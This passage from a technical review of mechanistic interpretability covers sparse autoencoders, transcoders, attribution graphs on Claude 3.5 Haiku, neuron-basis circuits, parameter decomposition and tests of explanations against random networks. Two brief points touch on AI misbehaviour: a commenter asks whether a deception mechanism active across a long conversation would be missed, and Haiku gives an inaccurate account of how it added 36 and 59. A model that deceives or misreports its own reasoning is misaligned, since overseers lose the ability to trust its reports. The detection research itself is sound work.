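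The published successes also cannot show how much of a model's behaviour has a compact circuit, because researchers choose tasks that look manageable and usually avoid those the model does badly. Wang and colleagues picked their task partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". Completing a few kinds of sentences and sequences is a tiny share of what a language model does, and much of the computation remains unexplained even for these tasks.

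Wang and colleagues defend narrow case studies by comparing them to model organisms in biology, which have produced discoveries that apply well beyond one species. The comparison has some support. Their study introduced path patching to language models and described backup heads before others found self-repair in other models. Induction heads, first identified in two-layer models, were also found in the indirect-object circuit.

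Some components also recur across tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Merullo and colleagues found components shared between the circuits for the indirect-object task and a task about the colours of objects. It also reports that Nainani and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit survived changes to the prompt but gained extra connections. Franco and colleagues found that the same heads handled prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, often using signals specific to the language.

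There is therefore stronger evidence that components recur across circuits than that their functions do. A researcher who recognises an induction head in a new circuit can make a good first guess about where it attends, but still has to test whether it is predicting the next word or, as in the sentence about Mary and John, identifying a name the model should not predict.

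## Learned components and attribution graphs in large models

The circuit reports of 2022 and 2023 mostly describe GPT-2 small in terms of attention heads and MLP layers, which are large components with many functions. The MLP layers that help the model choose a later year also contribute to everything else it writes. To find smaller components, researchers have trained a second network on the first one's activations and built circuits from what the second network learns. This method has let them trace computations in models that people use, but they trace them in an imperfect copy of each model.

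### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector x from a few directions in a large learned set, called a dictionary. It computes a strength for each direction and then adds the directions up:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Each column of W_dec is one direction, and b and c are constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_dec must keep a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without reducing the number of directions used. Researchers call the learned units features, though they may not match the features that the model itself uses.

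In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied this method to the one-layer model whose neurons had been hard to interpret. It extracted thousands of features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. In 2024 *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted millions of features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team held this feature at many times its normal maximum, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers. The SAE found the feature without being told to look for it, which is the main advantage of an SAE over a probe.

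### What dictionaries lose and split

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so the model predicts text less well when researchers replace the activations x with the reconstruction x̂. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of informal notes by an interpretability researcher, measures this drop in performance as lost training compute. A small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute. If loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05, for example, a 5 per cent rise in loss is equivalent to training with about 2.7 times less compute.

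The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose one direction is active with a correct strength of 3. The SAE minimises (3 − f)² + λf, so it settles at f = 3 − λ/2, which is always too small. Later designs use penalties that reduce this shrinkage.

A harder problem is that features split as the dictionary grows. Suppose that a mention of New York needs two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "US city" and one for "New York". Using both at strength 1 adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single direction halfway between them gives the same result at strength √2, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. A large dictionary has room for this specialised feature, and the general one then stops responding to New York. Researchers call this *absorption*. It can produce a feature that responds to US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Someone who looked only at that feature's strongest examples would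 probably label it "US cities".

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tested for feature splitting in a related kind of dictionary. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary reduces splitting but captures less of the model.

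Dictionaries also depend on the text used to train them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that SAEs trained on different datasets learn quite different features from the same model. Readable features alone do not show that an SAE has found a mechanism, since SAEs trained on random networks can produce them too.

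### From representations to computations

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. To connect a feature before an MLP layer to one after it, a researcher has to trace the first feature's effect through the layer's neurons, and their response to one feature depends on which other features are active.

A *transcoder* avoids this problem. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active features from a large set. Each feature has a reading vector and a writing vector. The direct influence of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its writing vector and the later feature's reading vector. Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits this way in 2024.

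Ameisen and colleagues extended the design to a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ, with residual stream x(ℓ) and real MLP output y(ℓ),

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for all layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y over all layers, plus a penalty that levels off as activations grow, so strong features shrink less.

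Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several layers, give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to features in the first layer. But the per-layer transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter explanation omits. If the original model works this way too, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

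The team trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder and call the result a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a researcher who studied only the replacement model would often be explaining a different output from the original's.

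### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build each attribution graph for a single prompt, correcting the replacement model's errors on that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the numbers it uses for normalisation, and hold both fixed.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder. At every layer and token, add an *error node*, a constant equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
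3. Calculate the direct influence of each feature, input token and error node on every later feature and on the output.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

After the second step, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. The error nodes guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

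With attention and normalisation fixed, only the features' own thresholds are nonlinear. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) adds up every direct path between them, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention heads. Suppose that s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, so it contributes 0.6, and that an error node contributes another 0.25. The input to t is then 0.85. If its threshold is 0.5, t becomes active at 0.85, and the graph accounts for all of this value, though nobody can interpret the part from the error node.

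A short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, the team takes the absolute value of each influence and scales the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. If the resulting matrix is A, the total influence over paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 70 per cent of the input to the answer, the first feature's influence along that path is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. The calculation ignores signs, so a feature that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it, and the 80 per cent figure does not measure how much of the answer the graph explains.

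### Dallas, rabbits and 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities or first worked out that the state was Texas. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and some Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

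To test the longer route, the team suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is a much stronger test than checking whether an intervention removes the original answer, because damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the substituted state's capital.

The second example is a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model represented possible rhymes before it began this line, as features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break. These features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The rabbit features promoted "like" through features for comparisons, and suppressing the rabbit features led to a different line that ended in "habit".

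The team could change the last word by injecting features for a different word, but only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

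To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimated the size of the sum and computed its last digit along separate paths. One path activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, a "lookup" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these features point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The network needs lookup features as an intermediate step because no feature can pick out, in a single step, exactly the pairs of numbers that add up to 5. A feature's input, before its threshold, is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a feature is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5.

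When the team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account seems right about the separate paths but less reliable for predicting exact answers.

The same lookup feature was active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and the model seems to calculate the year by adding the volume number to 1959. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, however, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1.

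### How much the interventions confirm

Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. The team calculates a graph's direct connections with attention held fixed, and usually holds it fixed in the interventions too. Under those conditions, if feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will almost certainly reduce B but might not change C. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether C changes as the graph predicts.

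Across 20 prompts, the influence a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. The team also made the same small changes to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

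The interventions can also be forceful. To change the answer, researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their activations, although these features are never negative in normal use. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The change from Austin to Sacramento is still convincing because it is so specific. The evidence is weaker when suppressing a feature only makes an answer less likely.

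Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They described their published examples as success cases and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Several of the failures have clear causes. One is that the method takes attention patterns as given. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head supplies "Sally", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one, not how the head found it. The 2021 analysis of two-layer models was more informative for this prompt. In a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified B as the right answer.

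In other cases, error nodes obscure the mechanism. Haiku refused a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not trace what led to the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the suppressed features exist, which the team discovered by comparing prompts about real and invented people.

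### Other laboratories' graphs

Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme built a public version of the method for open models, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then reviewed the replications in *Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). In Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku, they again found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a direct shortcut, so the basic result doesn't depend on one company's model or code.

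They also found odd heuristics. To rhyme with "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a feature for the actual rhyme. On the greater-than task in GPT-2, one feature promoted even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help in choosing a later year. The models may use these heuristics, but feature splitting in the transcoder could also make it look as if they do.

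Addition gives a more specific reason to doubt the transcoder's account. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry, much like the small networks trained on modular addition. Attribution graphs show a collection of lookup features instead. The review explains that transcoder training rewards preserving the information in an activation but not its geometry, so a transcoder can "shatter" a smooth curve into many separate features. Both accounts might predict the model's answers, but someone with only the lookup table would miss the rule that generates it.

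More training on the final output did not fix the problem of error nodes. In one experiment on GPT-2, it reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model's output distribution and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that the graphs could trace to the input rather than to error nodes fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Circuits made of neurons

All of these methods assume that a model's own neurons are a poor basis for circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this assumption on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the parents", and the reverse after "the parent", sometimes with other words in between. They built circuits from the components with the largest estimated effects and measured the circuits' faithfulness under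 mean ablation. They also checked whether ablating the circuit itself removed the preference for the correct verb.

Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons treated each coordinate of an MLP layer's output as a unit, although each coordinate mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

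Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using a better method of estimating effects, called RelP. It takes one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients takes several and can be noisy in deep models. RelP holds attention and normalisation fixed, as attribution graphs do, and treats each neuron's gate as a constant multiplier. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. Without this rule, a product such as 3 × 4 = 12 would be counted twice, since multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 12.

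With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced it almost perfectly. SAE circuits needed similar numbers of features. These similar sizes are good evidence that SAEs offer no advantage in sparsity on this task, but the result concerns four types of simple sentence and one published set of SAEs, with supporting results from two Gemma models. Neurons also have no reconstruction error and need no extra training. The circuits left attention heads working normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

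The connections were less compact. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve just over 80 per cent of the preference. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in a version of Llama trained for chat. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups like those in Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 similar questions.

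The Texas step is more credible because it appears in two models and with two kinds of component. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing what the earlier study had found, so the matching groups are weaker evidence than the changes in the answers. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons performed clearly worse than transcoders, but they tested neurons only after setting weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues note that nobody had simply replaced transcoder features with neurons in the same tracing method.

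### Features of the activations or of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a more basic objection to dictionaries. An SAE is trained on the activations at one point in a model, without information about what later layers do with them. It may therefore find *features of the activations*, which describe patterns in the data, rather than *features of the model*, which the model uses in its computations.

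Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features can use one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. Features for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" would need two active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even though the model never uses them. The preference can reverse when more colours and shapes are present at once. If three colours and three shapes are all active, representing every combination takes nine active features, while representing colours and shapes separately takes six. In both cases, the choice depends on the number of active features, not on how the model uses the information.

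In another example, a layer computes x² from ten neurons, each of the form ReLU(aᵢx + bᵢ). Later layers use only the weighted sum of the ten that approximates x². The weights of that sum are in the next matrix, not in the activations, so nothing in an SAE's training favours that direction. The SAE will probably find several others, and some may look meaningful because they respond to related values of x.

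Some readers objected in the comments on the post that researchers could check a feature by steering with it, since a pattern that the model ignores should have no effect. The authors replied that steering can show that a direction has an effect but can't distinguish the model's own feature from a similar direction. Another reader argued that knowing a model represents red squares is useful even if it stores colour and shape separately. That seems right for many purposes, such as detecting a topic, but such knowledge is less helpful for predicting what the model would do with a colour and shape it had never seen together.

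The authors agreed that their examples were not conclusive. They also accepted that transcoders, which use more information about the computation, share some of the problems. They favoured decomposing the weights directly as a remedy.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition treats a mechanism as a part of the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It splits the weights into components that should add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

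This version required too much computation and was too sensitive to its training settings to be practical. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced its large components with smaller pieces, each confined to one weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece outputs U_c scaled by how far its input points along V_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can describe computation in superposition.

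A second network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is for each token. Training pushes these estimates down and tests whether the original network still gives the same output when the unnecessary pieces are wholly or partly removed. The stochastic version tests random combinations of removals.

Checks that remove random sets of pieces can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose that 100 supposedly unnecessary pieces each change a logit by 1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the logit by about 5. Removing only the 50 that push upwards lowers the logit by 50, so the pieces are not irrelevant.

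Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore trained against the most damaging removals they could find. They applied this version, Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition, to the 28 million non-embedding parameters of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in total. The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less, and under standard training they gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy.

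The largest practical gain may be in analysing attention. SAEs and transcoders have had trouble with attention layers, and attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. The new method found pieces of attention layers that have specialised functions, some of them spread over several heads. The team also built attribution graphs from these pieces and used what they learned to change how the model predicts emoticons. Because the pieces are part of the original weights, such an edit changes the model itself rather than an imitation of it.

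In a forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team said that adversarial removal was important for identifying which pieces mattered. They thought this cast doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which remove pieces at random or delete as much as possible. They also called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a model of Haiku's size.

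One commenter worried that the method favours mechanisms used on only a few tokens. A mechanism for deception might be active throughout a long conversation, so the method could break it up or describe it badly. The results from a small model trained on ordinary text do not show whether this would happen.

### One prompt at a time

An attribution graph with a successful intervention can establish that a mechanism operated on a particular prompt. For example, the Texas features carried information that the model used to answer "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs of this kind. One good example is enough to answer some questions, such as whether a language model ever plans a rhyme before it writes the line.

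A single graph shows the steps for 36 + 59 but not a general method of addition. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. The plots showed that several labels were wrong. For example, a feature that had seemed to represent "the sum ends in 5" responded to adding a 6 and a 9. Such mistakes are probably more common among features for subjects like harmful requests, where nobody can list every input.

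Even closely related prompts can give different graphs. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as shared between languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. A feature's absence from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

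Studying more prompts helps researchers find common mechanisms but does little to reveal rare ones. If a mechanism operates on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 100 graphs has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Researchers could in principle avoid this problem by reading the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt, but interference weights connect many features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these weights by checking which features occur together in real text, but this also hides connections through which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

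Parameter decomposition has the advantage of finding pieces that belong to the whole network rather than to one prompt. But training uses a sample of text to determine which pieces are necessary, so it cannot identify a piece as necessary if that piece matters only on inputs missing from the sample.

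## Testing the explanations

A circuit or a list of features can look convincing and pass the usual checks but still be wrong. For example, a three-connection subgraph of GPT-2 small picks the right name 87 per cent of the time, but probably by a method that the whole model does not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a neuroscience experiment, argues that this problem affects the whole field.

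In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance. At a threshold of 5 per cent, 10,000 tests on noise give about 500 false positives.

The counterpart of the salmon in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Saliency maps, probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of such networks. Correcting for the number of tests would have fixed the salmon study, but it removes only the simplest errors here. Even with unlimited data, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Researchers may also measure something other than what they claim, as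 when a probe finds a concept and they conclude that the network uses it.

### Networks with known answers

The most direct check is to try a method on a network whose mechanism is already known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program describes how the network works. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on a network with superposition. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, instead consists of networks trained to follow chosen circuits, though the tasks are still simple because people have to write the circuits by hand.

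The benchmark *MIB* includes a network of this kind, trained to identify indirect objects through a known circuit. On this network, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5. For ordinary models, where nobody knows the true circuit, *MIB* measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so the best score is 0.

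| Method | Ranking of true edges (higher is better) | Faithfulness gap, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

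Exact patching had the smallest gap on GPT-2 small but was worse than guessing at finding the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that this may be because it was run on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately. EAP with mean ablation had a large gap but the second-best ranking of true edges. The columns describe different networks, and the faithfulness test uses corrupted prompts, which favours methods that also use them. Even so, a small gap does not guarantee that a method finds the right connections.

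The gap also reveals little about small circuits, which people have the best chance of understanding. *MIB* gives equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with up to 2 per cent of a model's edges account for only 2 per cent of the score. If a method's circuits failed completely up to that size and were perfect from 5 per cent upwards, its gap would still be only about 0.03.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The best entries combined several existing methods, or discarded edges with inconsistent effects, and reduced the gap to 0.02 on GPT-2 small. No method won on every measure. The published results omit scores for these entries on the network with the known circuit, so they do not show whether the new methods are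 better at finding a true mechanism.

*MIB* also tests how well methods can locate a chosen variable, such as the country a city is in. The score is the percentage of interchange interventions that produce the predicted output. For the country variable in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, sets of SAE features scored 50 and sets of ordinary activation coordinates scored 53. Distributed alignment search, which trains its directions on the chosen variable, scored 58. Two competition entries that added nonlinear functions to this search scored 70, but Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find variables that the model does not have.

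A low score is hard to interpret when the model may not represent the variable. Distributed alignment search for the carried 1 in two-digit addition scored 54 in Llama and 31, about chance, in Gemma-2-2B. The method may have failed, or the models may add without carrying, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to.

Another approach is to build a good set of features by hand and use it as a standard for comparison. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for the indirect-object task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describing each prompt by the recipient's name, the repeated name and the order of the two. Their feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average on all prompts. Adding a prompt's three features to the overall average should then approximately rebuild its activation.

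Researchers could change these attributes about as well with some newer types of SAE as with the handmade features, provided they had trained the SAEs on prompts from the task. This is a more favourable result for SAEs than *MIB*'s. However, Makelov and colleagues knew which attributes to use from the earlier circuit report, and they point out that describing a new task this way could take considerable work.

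### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can test a method without already knowing the network's mechanism by using a null model, a network that cannot contain what they are looking for. They run the same method on it and check whether the results are worse than on the original network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on copies from before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also fed trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even repeated words had unrelated inputs.

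A language model described a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens had activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well in many cases.

Features in random networks tended to respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which made them easy to describe and so earned them high scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

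A random network can have readable features because it still processes the same token the same way each time. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is a sum of the same features in new directions. The SAE may therefore be recovering the structure of the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make data look sparser than it is, and left open which effect matters more.

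The scores overlapped less in small models, and Anthropic had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random networks in a one-layer model. In models that play chess, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A knight fork has no token of its own, so a random network cannot just pass it on from the input. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs find anything of value in trained language models, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing.

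Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first generated artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE all explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common.

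They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some of the SAEs' parts held at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of feature descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

The closest match came from an SAE that was only partly random. Its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction can do this and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a target at right angles to its starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these directions could learn a great deal. With completely fixed directions, the SAE's editing score fell to between 0.57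 and 0.62, but it could still match a fully trained SAE at detecting a concept from one feature, with both scoring 0.70 at one level of sparsity. The editing test can therefore expose a fully random dictionary that the concept test might miss. None of the three tests clearly separates a partly learned dictionary from a fully trained one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to a number of randomised networks and calculate

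p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (1 + random networks tested)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The comparison doesn't have to take much compute, because some null models only require randomly rotating a layer's activations or shuffling labels.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. The token embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained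 layers raised it slightly. The model had learned some geography, but most of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

These results depend on what the researchers randomise. A comparison that keeps the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything, while one that also randomises the embeddings tests whether the network learned anything.

### Causal scrubbing and statistical tests

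*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a detailed hypothesis about how a network works. If the hypothesis is right, researchers should be able to change everything it treats as irrelevant without affecting the network's performance. The procedure is as follows:

1. State which parts of the network matter and what each one represents.
2. Choose an input. For each part that matters, find another input on which it should represent the same thing, and use its activation from there.
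3. For each part that supposedly does not matter, use its activation on an input chosen at random.
4. Do the same for the parts that feed into these, working back to the start of the network.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with its original performance.

In the earlier example, a network adds x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that one activation stores x + y and another stores z. To test this on the input 1, 2, 3, researchers could replace the first activation with its value on the input 0, 3, 8, where x + y is also 3, and the second with its value on 7, 5, 3, where z is also 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 6. But if the first activation stores only x, and y reaches the output through a part that the hypothesis ignores, the first activation now supplies 0 and the ignored part supplies the y of some random input. If that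 y is 9, the network outputs 0 + 9 + 3 = 12.

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable changes the output as predicted. Causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when the variables do, so it is good at exposing missing parts of a hypothesis but less good at exposing unnecessary detail. If the first activation stores the sum of x and y, a hypothesis that it stores x and y separately would also pass, because researchers would only swap in activations from inputs with the same x and the same y. A hypothesis that it stores twice the sum would pass too, because inputs with equal sums also have equal doubled sums. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step permits no real changes and passes automatically.

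In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed a set of statistical tests for circuits. One checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Another checks whether the rest of the network still carries information about how well the model does. A third checks whether each edge in the circuit contributes more than irrelevant edges added at random. Circuits that people had built into networks met these standards well, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

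The null hypothesis of the first test is that the circuit and the model perform equally well, so a circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. If a circuit does better than the model on 12 of 20 prompts, the difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.5), but if it does better on 600 of 1,000, it is clearly not equivalent to the model. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of equivalence when there are few prompts.

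### Results that change with the sample

Faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation. Circuits often change with the wording of the prompts, and can also change when researchers draw new prompts of the same kind. One of the competition teams noticed that EAP-IG gave some edges a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others.

Suppose an edge raises the logit difference by 2 on 55 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest. Its true average effect is 0.2, but the average would be negative in about one in seven samples of 100 prompts. A researcher with only one sample could not tell whether its sign was wrong. The team therefore drew repeated samples from its own data (*bootstrapping*) and kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign. Together with other changes to edge selection, this gave some of the smallest faithfulness gaps in the competition. But on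 multiple-choice questions in Llama, the gap was larger than with ordinary EAP-IG, at 0.45 compared with 0.14.

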